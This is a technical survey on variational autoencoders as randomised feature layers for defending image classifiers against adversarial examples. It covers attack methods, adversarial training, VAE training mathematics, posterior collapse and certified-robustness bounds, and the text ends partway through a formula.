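# Variational autoencoders as a source of random features in defences against adversarial examples

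## Adversarial examples and networks that use random numbers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that encodes each input, such as an image, as a probability distribution, draws a random sample from that distribution, and rebuilds the input from the sample. The values inside the network therefore vary between runs, even on the same input. As a defence against adversarial examples, researchers since 2016 have built this kind of randomness into image classifiers, and have put whole VAEs in front of classifiers or in place of them.

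The change can be too small for any viewer to detect. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, fooled a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained adversarial examples using only a weighted sum. Suppose a classifier's score for "cat" is a sum of $n$ pixel values, each multiplied by a weight, and the weights have average size $m$. An attacker who shifts every pixel by a small amount $\epsilon$, up or down to match the sign of its weight, moves the score by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each can move by 3% of its range, the score moves by about 92 times the size of a typical weight. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically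 move the score by less than twice the size of a typical weight. So a network that tolerates a lot of random noise can still fail on a chosen change that is no larger.

### What the attacker may change and what the attacker knows

The attacker's changes need a limit, because an attacker who could repaint the whole picture could turn a horse into a ship, and "ship" would then be the correct label. Researchers limit the distance between the original and the altered image. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, the $L_2$ distance is the Euclidean distance, and the $L_0$ distance is the number of pixels that differ. The most common limit for small colour images is an $L_\infty$ distance of 8/255, which lets the attacker raise or lower every pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

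Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, adopted this limit because they reasoned that no change within it should alter an image's true label. However, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people images that had fooled their best network and estimated that around 10% of adversarial images at this limit no longer fit their original label.

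A threat model states the limit and what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's parameters and can compute its gradients, which measure how fast each output changes as each pixel value changes. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the outputs, but can still send many queries, or train a substitute network and attack that instead, because adversarial examples made for one network often work on another.

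Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every allowed change. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size, and the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. In practice, researchers run an attack and count the images that the classifier still gets right. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues stress that this gives only an upper bound. A reported robust accuracy of 60% means that the attack failed on 60% of the images, and a better attack may lower the figure. The figure therefore means little without the name of the attack and the size of the allowed change.

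Most of the experiments use two small datasets. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck. Each includes 10,000 test images. MNIST is much easier to defend, so good results on it alone are weak evidence for a defence. Its pixels are nearly all black or white, so researchers usually allow a far larger change than on CIFAR-10, often 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but rounding each pixel to black or white would still undo most of that change.

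### Four attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. Let $L(x, y)$ be the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label $y$ of image $x$. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only its signs, and moves every pixel by the full allowance:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

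With $\epsilon = 0.25$ this was enough to make one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step on a smaller scale. The attacker starts from a random point within the limit, takes a step of size $\alpha$ along the signs of the gradient, clips any pixel that has strayed too far from its original value, and computes a new gradient from there:

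$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_k + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k, y))\big).$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard test. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around single test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

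PGD fixes the size of the change and looks for the greatest loss. The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class. The attacker minimises

$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x + \delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the change and $f$ is zero or less exactly when the network outputs the chosen class. The constant $c$ sets how much success matters relative to size, and a binary search finds the smallest value that still works. Carlini and Wagner aimed the attack at defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Theirs succeeded on every image. Many later papers borrow only the loss function from this attack and run it inside PGD, so "CW" in a results table can mean either procedure.

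AutoAttack came out of the discovery that PGD, too, can fail badly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of the failures to a fixed step size and to the usual loss, whose gradient shrinks to almost nothing when a network is very confident. They combined four attacks that need no tuning:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the usual loss
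- the same procedure with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's scores
- FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest successful change
- Square Attack, a black-box random search

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. One CIFAR-10 network still classified 79.67% of images correctly under the first attack alone, but 40.22% under all four. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 deterministic models, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them.

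Even so, AutoAttack is a minimum test. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, with full knowledge of how that defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) built such attacks against thirteen published defences. All thirteen lost a substantial part of their claimed accuracy, though nearly all of the original papers had already tried adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have been enough for every defence.

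### Adversarial training and the CIFAR-10 yardstick

Adversarial training is the defence that has best withstood these tests. At each step of training, an attack alters the training images, and the network then learns from the altered images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two levels,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big],$$

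in which the inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training of the parameters $\theta$. It is expensive: with a ten-step attack, each training step costs about nine times as much as usual, by the estimate of Bartoldson and colleagues.

The protection a network gains from training on adversarial examples depends heavily on the attack used to make them. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM examples and cut the MNIST error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size, and the error under FGSM was 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. They added this noise only to the input and only during training, so the result does not settle what noise inside a network might do at test time. Mądry and colleagues then found that FGSM training gives no protection against PGD when the allowed change is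 large. Training on PGD examples worked better, and their MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest white-box attack they tried, with changes limited to 0.3.

On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, accuracy was 45.8% under attack and 87.3% on unaltered images. In the same experiments, white-box access made a seven-step PGD attack more effective. The attack left 50.0% accuracy when computed on the network itself and 64.2% when computed on an independently trained copy.

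Robustness has improved slowly since then. AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues to 44.04%. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% in 2024, with 300 million synthetic training images. They also fitted curves for how robustness grows with network and training set size, and these level off near 90%, about the same accuracy as their human subjects. As of July 2026, the top RobustBench result was only slightly above 74%. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared RobustBench's 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 and found an average AutoAttack accuracy of 53.44%, with a best of 75.28%. The best model correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifiers. All 98 models date from 2024 or earlier.

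The leading model uses a method that Amini and colleagues introduced in *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies the features of an already robust network after training. They measured its accuracy at 78.21% under a 50-step PGD attack, three points higher than under AutoAttack, which suggests how much the choice of attack can matter even for a sound defence.

Any CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 should be compared with about 75% accuracy under AutoAttack, although something nearer 50% might be a reasonable standard for a small network without special training data. The ranking is a poor guide to which training method is best because, as *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) points out, the entries differ widely in architecture, training budget and use of synthetic images. A fair test of added randomness compares a network with the same network, trained in the same way, without the randomness.

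### Networks that draw random numbers

Another limitation of RobustBench is that it excludes randomised classifiers. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues accept that randomness can help, but they argue that it often makes standard attacks less effective without making the network much more robust, and they knew of no standard test that reliably evaluates randomised classifiers. Defences that use VAE-style noise at test time are therefore not on the main leaderboard, and their figures come mostly from the papers that propose them.

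A stochastic neural network is a network whose output for a fixed input depends on random numbers drawn during the computation. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, write it as a function $f(x, \Theta)$ of the input $x$ and a random vector $\Theta$. The prediction is the expected output over all possible draws, which in practice means an average over a limited number $S$ of them:

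$$\mathbb{E}_\Theta[f(x, \Theta)] \approx \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} f(x, \theta_s).$$

Suppose three random draws for one photograph give "cat" probabilities of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6, with the remainder going to "dog". The average for "cat" is 0.57, so the answer is "cat", although the second draw alone would have given "dog". Whether such an image counts as correctly classified can depend on the draws, so robust accuracy is also random. Croce and Hein dealt with this by averaging over five runs.

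Randomness also makes the attacker's job harder, because the attacker computes the gradient with one set of draws and the network makes its prediction with another. The standard response is expectation over transformation (EoT), which averages gradients over many draws before each step. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step in nine evaluations of randomised defences. Robust accuracy was below the published figure every time, in seven cases by more than ten percentage points. For one defence that combined randomness with adversarial training, it fell from 52.8% to 26.3%. Given these results, until somebody has attacked a randomised network properly, high robust accuracy is as likely to reflect gradient obfuscation (gradients that mislead the attack while adversarial examples still exist nearby) as actual robustness.

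*Faults That Fortify* (Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues, 2026) lists three places where designers can put randomness: inputs, intermediate features and parameters. To randomise the input, a defence might resize each image by a random amount and pad the edges before classifying it. Intermediate features are the values that a network's layers compute from an input, and the simplest way to randomise them is to add noise to a layer's output. A VAE also adds noise to intermediate features, but the network computes how much to add for each input. Randomising the parameters means varying the network's weights. A Bayesian neural network, for example, has a probability distribution over its weights instead of single values, and draws a set of weights before it makes a prediction.

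This leaves two questions about VAEs. The first is whether their randomness protects a classifier at all when the attacker averages over the random draws and the baseline is the same network without noise. The second is whether it matters that a VAE adds noise to the features rather than the weights.

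## How a variational autoencoder makes its features random

An ordinary autoencoder consists of two networks that are trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that list. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt image, for example the sum of the squared pixel differences. Because the list is much shorter than the image, the encoder cannot just copy the pixels and has to summarise the image. Neither network contains any randomness, so the same image always produces the same list.

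Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, replaced each number in the description with a probability distribution. Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014), in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*, independently developed much the same design and called its first half a "stochastic encoder". Both groups wanted a model that could generate new data, and neither paper dealt with adversarial examples. They treated the numbers in the description as latent variables, written $z$, which are unobserved quantities assumed to have given rise to the image. The model generates a new image by drawing $z$ from a fixed distribution, called the prior, and running the decoder on it. Many values of $z$ could have produced a given image, so the encoder outputs a distribution over plausible values instead of a single value.

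VAEs are still common, mostly as components of larger systems. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives the example of latent diffusion models, image generators that use a VAE to compress images before the main network works on them.

### One pass through the network

For each latent variable, the encoder computes a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ (the spread) from the image. A random number generator then supplies $\epsilon$, a draw from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The latent variable is

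$$z = \mu + \sigma \epsilon,$$

and the decoder rebuilds the image from it. If the mean is 1.2 and the spread 0.5, a draw of $\epsilon = -0.8$ gives $z = 0.8$, and a draw of $\epsilon = 0.6$ gives $z = 1.5$. About two thirds of all draws put $z$ between 0.7 and 1.7.

In most VAEs the noise in one latent variable is independent of the noise in the others. Rezende and colleagues also tried correlated noise, and the average length of an encoded MNIST digit fell only from 87.3 to 86.6 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

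The draw of $z$ is usually the only random step. In theory the decoder outputs a distribution over images, but common implementations return only its mean. Ghosh, Sajjadi and colleagues (2019), in *From Variational to Deterministic Autoencoders*, therefore describe a VAE as a deterministic autoencoder with Gaussian noise added to the decoder's input.

### The training objective

Noise makes the decoder's job harder, so an encoder trained only to help with reconstruction would shrink every spread towards zero. The training objective of a VAE has a second term that prevents this. It comes from the attempt to maximise $\log p(x)$, the log of the probability that the model gives to a training image $x$. That probability is an integral over every possible $z$,

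$$p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\, p(z)\, dz,$$

which nobody can compute when the decoder is a neural network. However, $p(x) = p(x,z)/p(z \mid x)$ holds for any single value of $z$. Take logs, add and subtract $\log q(z \mid x)$, where $q(z \mid x)$ is the encoder's distribution, and average over values of $z$ drawn from the encoder:

$$\log p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(x,z) - \log q(z \mid x)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big).$$

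The last term is a KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another: it is the average of $\log q - \log p$ over draws from $q$. Here it compares the encoder's distribution with the exact distribution of $z$ given the image. Nobody can compute this term either, but a KL divergence is never negative, so the remaining term can never exceed $\log p(x)$. That remaining term is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Writing $p(x,z)$ as $p(x \mid z)\,p(z)$ splits it into two parts that a computer can handle:

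$$\mathrm{ELBO} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The reconstruction term, $\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x \mid z)]$, is high when the decoder rebuilds the image well from random draws of $z$. If the decoder's distribution over images is Gaussian with variance $s^2$, this term equals minus the average squared error divided by $2s^2$, plus a constant. The KL term is a cost for moving the encoder's distribution away from the prior. With a standard normal prior, Kingma and Welling solved it exactly. Each latent variable costs

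$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\big).$$

For a mean of 1.2 and a spread of 0.5, this is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1.44 + 0.25 - 1 + 1.386) \approx 1.04$ nats. The value is zero only if the mean is 0 and the spread is 1, and the variable then has the same distribution for every image.

Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, treat each latent variable as a noisy communication channel. The KL divergence, averaged over images, is an upper limit on how much information about an image gets through. They tested this with white shapes on a black background. They gave a model each shape's true position, size, type and rotation, with learned noise on every factor, and raised the permitted KL divergence during training. At 3.1 nats the model reproduced only a shape's position. It added size by 7.3 nats, type by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. When the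 limit was low, the model transmitted the information that reduced pixel error most.

### Gradients through a random draw

Training the encoder requires the gradient of the ELBO with respect to the encoder's parameters $\phi$. Ordinary calculus gives the gradient of the KL term. The reconstruction term is harder because it is an average over draws of $z$, and $\phi$ determines the distribution of $z$. A random number generator returns only the sampled value of $z$, with no information about how that value would have changed if the mean had been slightly higher.

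One older solution is to multiply the loss for each draw by the gradient of $\log q_\phi(z \mid x)$. This gives the right answer on average, but the estimates vary so much that Kingma and Welling considered it impractical. They used reparameterisation instead: they wrote the draw as $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, so that all the randomness is in $\epsilon$, whose distribution does not depend on $\phi$. The gradient can then move inside the average:

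$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[f(z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\nabla_\phi f(\mu + \sigma \epsilon)\big].$$

Once $\epsilon$ is fixed, $z$ is an ordinary function of the mean and the spread. Raising the mean raises $z$ by the same amount, and raising the spread changes $z$ by $\epsilon$ times the increase in the spread.

Reparameterisation gives a lower-variance estimate even with one variable. Let the loss be $(1.6 - z)^2$, with the mean at 1.2 and the spread at 0.5 as before. The true slope of the average loss with respect to the mean is $-0.8$. An estimate of this slope from a single draw has a variance of 1 with reparameterisation and about 6.1 with the older method. The gap widens in larger models. Rezende and colleagues showed that the older method's variance grows in proportion to the number of latent variables, whereas the variance of their own method stays below a constant.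 Kingma and Welling found that one draw per image was enough when they trained on batches of 100 images.

Reparameterisation also lets an attacker with white-box access fix $\epsilon$ and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, through the decoder, the random draw and the encoder. A VAE layer therefore does not block gradients the way rounding would. Each gradient is correct for only one value of $\epsilon$, so the attacker still needs expectation over transformation.

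### How large the noise becomes

A toy case shows how the two terms of the ELBO settle the spread. The "image" is a single number, $x = 1.6$, the decoder outputs $z$ unchanged, and the decoder's variance $s^2$ is 1/3. Leaving out constants, training minimises

$$\tfrac{3}{2}\big[(1.6 - \mu)^2 + \sigma^2\big] + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\big),$$

where $\beta$ is 1 in an ordinary VAE. The reconstruction part grows with $\sigma^2$, so it always favours a smaller spread. The KL part favours a spread of 1, and it rises without limit as the spread approaches zero, so the noise never disappears entirely. The two forces balance at a spread of 0.5. The mean settles at 1.2, short of the 1.6 that would give the best reconstruction, because the KL part also draws it towards zero.

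For any decoder that is a straight-line function of a single $z$, the balance is at

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\beta s^2}{\beta s^2 + w^2},$$

where $w$ is the slope, that is, how far the output moves when $z$ moves by one. With $\beta = 1$ this agrees with the result for linear VAEs in Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*. A linear decoder has the same slope everywhere, so every image gets the same spread. In a deep decoder the slope changes from place to place, and the encoder can learn to use less noise for images whose reconstruction depends more delicately on $z$. This is why the noise in a VAE depends on the input. It also means that ordinary VAE training puts the least noise on the features to which the output is most sensitive, which is probably not what someone designing a defence would choose.

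A beta-VAE is a VAE whose designer sets $\beta$ to a value other than 1. In the toy case with a fixed decoder, changing $\beta$ has the following effect.

| $\beta$ | Mean | Spread | KL cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.55 | 0.18 | 2.43 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.30 |

A larger $\beta$ increases the noise and pulls the means of different images closer together, so their distributions overlap more. Burgess and colleagues argue that this overlap encourages the encoder to put similar images next to each other, because mixing up similar images adds the least reconstruction error. In their experiment with a blob at varying positions, an ordinary VAE had places where a tiny step in $z$ made the reconstructed blob jump, but a beta-VAE with $\beta = 150$ did not.

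Increasing $\beta$ blurs the reconstructions. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) points out that, for a Gaussian decoder, multiplying the KL term by $\beta$ is equivalent to multiplying the decoder's variance by $\beta$, so a large $\beta$ amounts to assuming that images are noisy. *Disentangling Variational Autoencoders* (2022) compared five values of $\beta$ from 1 to 20 on MNIST, and at 20 the reconstructed digits were unrecognisable.

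The value of $\beta$ alone is a poor measure of how noisy a VAE is, because its effect depends on the decoder's variance and on how the program adds up pixel errors. Burgess and colleagues used 150, while *Exploring coupled tropical Pacific variability within a Multi-branch β-Variational Autoencoder* (2026) used 0.0005 on climate data to keep reconstructions accurate. Comparing the learned spreads with the distances between the means of different images gives a much better measure of the noise.

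### Posterior collapse

In posterior collapse, a latent variable has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 for every image. It then adds nothing to the KL term and carries no information about the image, and the decoder learns not to use it. Collapse can affect a few latent variables or all of them.

The formula for the spread shows how this state can sustain itself. If the decoder ignores a variable, the slope $w$ is zero and the best spread is exactly 1. The variable then contains only noise, so using it would not improve the reconstruction. Lucas and colleagues showed that the decoder's variance determines whether training can escape this state. In a linear VAE, each latent variable can capture one direction in which the data vary. If the data vary by less than $s^2$ in that direction, the model does better by treating the variation as noise, and the variable collapses. According to *Posterior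 Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), collapse occurs when the decoder's variance exceeds the variance of the data in their most variable direction.

Lucas and colleagues measured collapse in deep VAEs with 200 latent variables, trained on MNIST with transformed pixel values. They counted a variable as collapsed if its KL divergence from the prior was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of images. With the decoder's variance fixed at 10, 89.9% of the variables had collapsed. The share fell to 27.4% at a variance of 1, 3.3% at 0.1 and zero at 0.01. Many public implementations use a variance of 1. The pattern was less regular for photographs of faces, with 2.5% collapsed at a variance of 1 but 32.7% at 0.1. When the network learned the variance on MNIST, between 23% and 74% of the variables still collapsed, depending on the starting value.

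The usual remedy is to start training with a low weight on the KL term and raise it gradually, but Lucas and colleagues found that the variables typically collapsed again once the weight reached its normal value. Researchers are still proposing fixes. *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (Song, Kim and Lee, 2025) defines collapse for individual data points instead of for a whole dataset, and adds a loss term to control it. *λ-VAE* (2026) lists several earlier families of solutions and adds another.

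Collapse matters for a defence because a network can have very noisy features while almost none of the noise reaches its output. This happens, for example, when 180 of its 200 variables have collapsed. If all the variables collapse, neither an attacker nor the image itself can change the output through them. A classifier that depended on such features would give every picture the same label and be right about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. Measurements of noise in the features are therefore of little use without the accuracy on unaltered images.

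### How this differs from other noise in neural networks

Researchers added noise to networks during training long before the VAE. A denoising autoencoder, for example, receives a corrupted image and learns to rebuild the clean one. In *Denoising Criterion for Variational Auto-Encoding Framework*, Im, Ahn and colleagues (2015) contrast this with the VAE, which adds noise in a hidden layer and has a training objective that encourages that noise. They also found that a combination of the two modelled MNIST digits and a set of face images better than a VAE alone.

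Other networks also have noise in their hidden layers. Dropout sets randomly chosen features to zero during training, with the same probability for every image. Inspired by dropout, *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* (2014) describes autoencoders that add noise to the input and hidden units or multiply them by noise. In all these designs, a person chooses the kind and strength of the noise. In a VAE, a person chooses the Gaussian form, the prior and $\beta$, but the encoder computes a separate spread for each latent variable and image.

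The most similar method is fixed Gaussian noise, which gives every latent variable the same spread for every image. A network can make this noise ineffective by making its features larger. If the noise has a spread of 1 and the means of two images are 100 apart, the noise is too small to make the decoder confuse them. Ghosh and colleagues tested a VAE with fixed noise, which they called a constant-variance VAE. Its KL term reduces to a penalty on the squared means, which keeps the features from growing in this way. A classifier with fixed noise and no such penalty can enlarge its features until the noise has little effect.

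Ghosh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of VAE on image quality, using a standard score for which lower is better. When rebuilding CIFAR-10 images, the constant-variance VAE scored 37.7 and the ordinary VAE 57.9. But when generating new MNIST digits from a simple Gaussian, the constant-variance VAE scored 33.8 and the ordinary VAE 19.2. Autoencoders with no noise, but with other constraints on the decoder, were competitive with both. So a learned spread is not clearly better than a fixed one, even for the purpose VAEs were designed for. A defence that uses a learned spread should therefore be compared with one that uses fixed noise.

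### Stochastic mode and mean mode

A trained encoder can run in two modes. In stochastic mode, the network draws $z$ at random and bases its prediction on one draw or on the average over several. In mean mode, it sets $z = \mu$ and ignores the spread.

The two modes can disagree, even when stochastic mode averages over very many draws. If a classifier outputs "cat" whenever $z$ is between 1.0 and 1.4, its output for an image with a mean of 1.2 is "cat" in mean mode. With a spread of 0.5, only 31% of the draws land in that range, so the majority output in stochastic mode is something else. If the classifier instead outputs "cat" whenever $z$ is above 1.0, 66% of the draws give "cat" and the modes agree. The noise also doesn't move the boundary in this second case, so an attacker has to push the mean below 1.0 to change the majority output, just as in mean mode.

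**A VAE in mean mode has no randomness at test time.** Its weights are fixed and its encoder is deterministic, so the same image always gives the same output and an attacker can run PGD without averaging gradients over random draws. Training noise may still have made the network smoother, which could make it more robust, but that benefit would come from the trained weights. Arguments that the attacker cannot predict the random draw do not apply.

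Mean mode is also more common when people use a VAE's features for another task. *Improving VAE-based Representation Learning* (2022) trained classifiers on features from a VAE for MNIST, and the mean gave better accuracy than either one random sample or 100. Researchers also choose between the mean and random samples when they use classifiers with a VAE-style encoder, such as the variational information bottleneck, or attack VAEs themselves. In *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (2018), Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle kept the random draws and averaged each measurement over 128 attacks.

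A model can be called a variational autoencoder without producing random features. The VQ-VAE, a popular design that replaces the encoder's output with the nearest entry in a learned list, is deterministic in both training and use, as Ghosh and colleagues note.

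## Why noise in the features can limit the damage of a small change

The main theoretical argument for random features applies to stochastic mode with many draws of $z$. Slightly changing an image also changes the distribution the encoder outputs for it. If the new distribution overlaps heavily with the old one, most values of $z$ are about as likely under either image, so the average prediction cannot change much. This would hold even against an attacker who knew every parameter and had unlimited computing power.

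### How overlap limits the change

Let $q$ be the encoder's distribution over $z$ for the original image and $q'$ its distribution for the attacked image. Let $g(z)$ be the probability, between 0 and 1, that the later layers give to "cat" for a particular $z$. The attack lowers the averaged probability of "cat" by

$$\int g(z)\,\big(q(z) - q'(z)\big)\,dz.$$

This is largest when $g$ is 1 wherever $q$ exceeds $q'$ and 0 everywhere else. It then equals the total variation distance between $q$ and $q'$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018) note in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians* that applying the same function to both variables cannot increase this distance. Adding layers after $z$ therefore cannot bypass the limit.

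Suppose there is one latent variable, with the same spread $\sigma$ for both images and means that are $d$ apart. The two bell curves cross halfway between the means. A draw lands on the original image's side of the crossing with probability $\Phi(d/2\sigma)$ for the original image and $\Phi(-d/2\sigma)$ for the attacked one, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. The averaged probability of any class can therefore change by at most

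$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right) - 1.$$

With a shift of 0.2 and a spread of 0.5, the probability of a class can change by at most about 0.16. If the network gave "cat" 0.70 and "dog" 0.30 before the attack, "cat" keeps at least 0.54 and remains the prediction. With a shift of 2 and the same spread, the limit is about 0.95, which is too large to guarantee that the prediction stays the same.

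With several latent variables, $d/\sigma$ becomes the square root of the sum of the squared ratios for the individual variables, so small shifts add up. An attack that moves each of 100 means by 0.2 has the same limit of 0.95 as one that moves a single mean by 2.

### What the argument needs

The bound itself is a theorem, but it protects a classifier only under four conditions:

- No allowed change to the image moves the mean far, compared with the spread.
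- The spread does not shrink under attack.
- The network averages over many draws.
- The classifier stays accurate despite the noise.

The condition on the spread matters because an attack can change the averaged probability without moving the mean. If an attack halves the spread from 0.5 to 0.25, the averaged probability can change by 0.32, enough to overturn a decision of 0.70 to 0.30. For unequal spreads, Devroye and colleagues give an upper bound with one term for the shift of the mean and another for the relative change in variance, so a designer has to control both.

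Averaging many draws matters because the bound applies to the exact average, which a network can only estimate. Suppose each draw gives one vote, and an attack has reduced the share of votes for the correct label, "cat", from 70% to 54%. A single draw is wrong 46% of the time. A majority vote over 100 draws is wrong about 20% of the time, and a majority vote over 1,000 draws is wrong less than 1% of the time.

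A larger noise spread always tightens the bound on the damage from a small change, but a designer can add only so much noise before the classifier loses accuracy. Overwhelming noise leaves the features with almost no information about the image, as posterior collapse does.

Ordinary VAE training does not guarantee that the encoder's mean will move little, or that its spread will stay large, when an image is slightly altered. Training minimises the KL term only on average over the training images, and the term does not compare an image with altered versions of it. In the earlier example, the encoder output had a mean of 1.2 and a spread of 0.5. If an attack moves the mean to −0.8, the shift is 2 and the overlap is almost gone, yet the KL term falls from 1.04 to 0.64 nats because −0.8 is closer to zero. The term does penalise small spreads, but reducing the spread from 0.5 to 0.05 adds only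 2.2 nats, and adds nothing to the training loss if it happens only on attacked images. The overlap argument therefore applies to a VAE only with some further constraint, which certified VAEs try to add.

### Guarantees from noise of a fixed size

One solution is to fix the noise in advance and limit how far the layers before it can move the features. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, called their version PixelDP. Differential privacy is a method of answering questions about a database with enough added noise that changing one record barely affects the distribution of answers. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. For any change up to a chosen size $L$, the averaged score $s$ of every class then satisfies

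$$\mathbb{E}[s(x)] \le e^{a}\,\mathbb{E}[s(x')] + b,$$

where $x'$ is the attacked image and smaller values of $a$ and $b$ require more noise. The same inequality holds with $x$ and $x'$ exchanged. If the leading class is far enough ahead, no allowed change can make another class overtake it, and the network can issue a certificate for that image. A certificate covers every attack of the stated size, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

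The required noise is proportional to the sensitivity of the layers before it, which is the most they can magnify a difference between two inputs. Lecuyer and colleagues usually add the noise after the first layer, where the sensitivity is easy to calculate. To add it deeper in the network, they would have to multiply the limits of successive layers, and the product soon overestimates the sensitivity too much to be useful. They also found that training with noise in a hidden layer increases the sensitivity of the layers before it, which cancels the guarantee. They prevented this by rescaling those layers' weights during training.

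Their design for large photographs comes closest to a VAE. They trained a small autoencoder with noise after its first layer and placed it in front of an existing classifier, which they then adjusted briefly. Unlike in a VAE, the spread of the noise was the same for every image.

The privacy inequality is stricter than it needs to be. The main experiments set $a$ to 1 and $b$ to 0.05, so the spread of the noise was about 2.5 times the largest shift that an attack of size $L$ can cause. With two classes, the leading class then needs an averaged score of about 0.90 for a certificate. The overlap bound shows that 0.66 would be enough for the same noise and attack.

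Randomised smoothing gets more out of the noise. In its standard form, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced in 2019, it adds Gaussian noise to the pixels and returns the class that wins most often over many draws. Däubener and Fischer point out that this differs from PixelDP, which averages the scores. If the two leading classes win with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the decision is safe against every change with an $L_2$ size below

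$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

For probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, the radius is $0.52\sigma$, almost the same as the overlap bound gives. For 0.99 and 0.01, it is $2.33\sigma$, against $1.32\sigma$ from the overlap bound, because the formula accounts for how confident the original prediction was. Noise on the pixels also satisfies two of the four conditions, because the mean moves by exactly as much as the attacker moves the image and the spread never changes. The same formula works for fixed noise in a hidden layer, but the radius then refers to movement in the features, so it is still necessary to bound how far a change in the image can move them.

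Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, extended the theory to noise from the exponential family, a broad class of distributions that includes the Gaussian, and to noise at any layer. If an allowed change can move the features before the noise by at most $\Delta$, the KL divergence between the clean and attacked output distributions is at most $\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$. The layers after the noise do not appear in this limit at all. From it, Pinot and colleagues derived a limit on how much accuracy an attack can cost a network that answers from a single draw:

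$$1 - e^{-\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[e^{-H(x)}\big],$$

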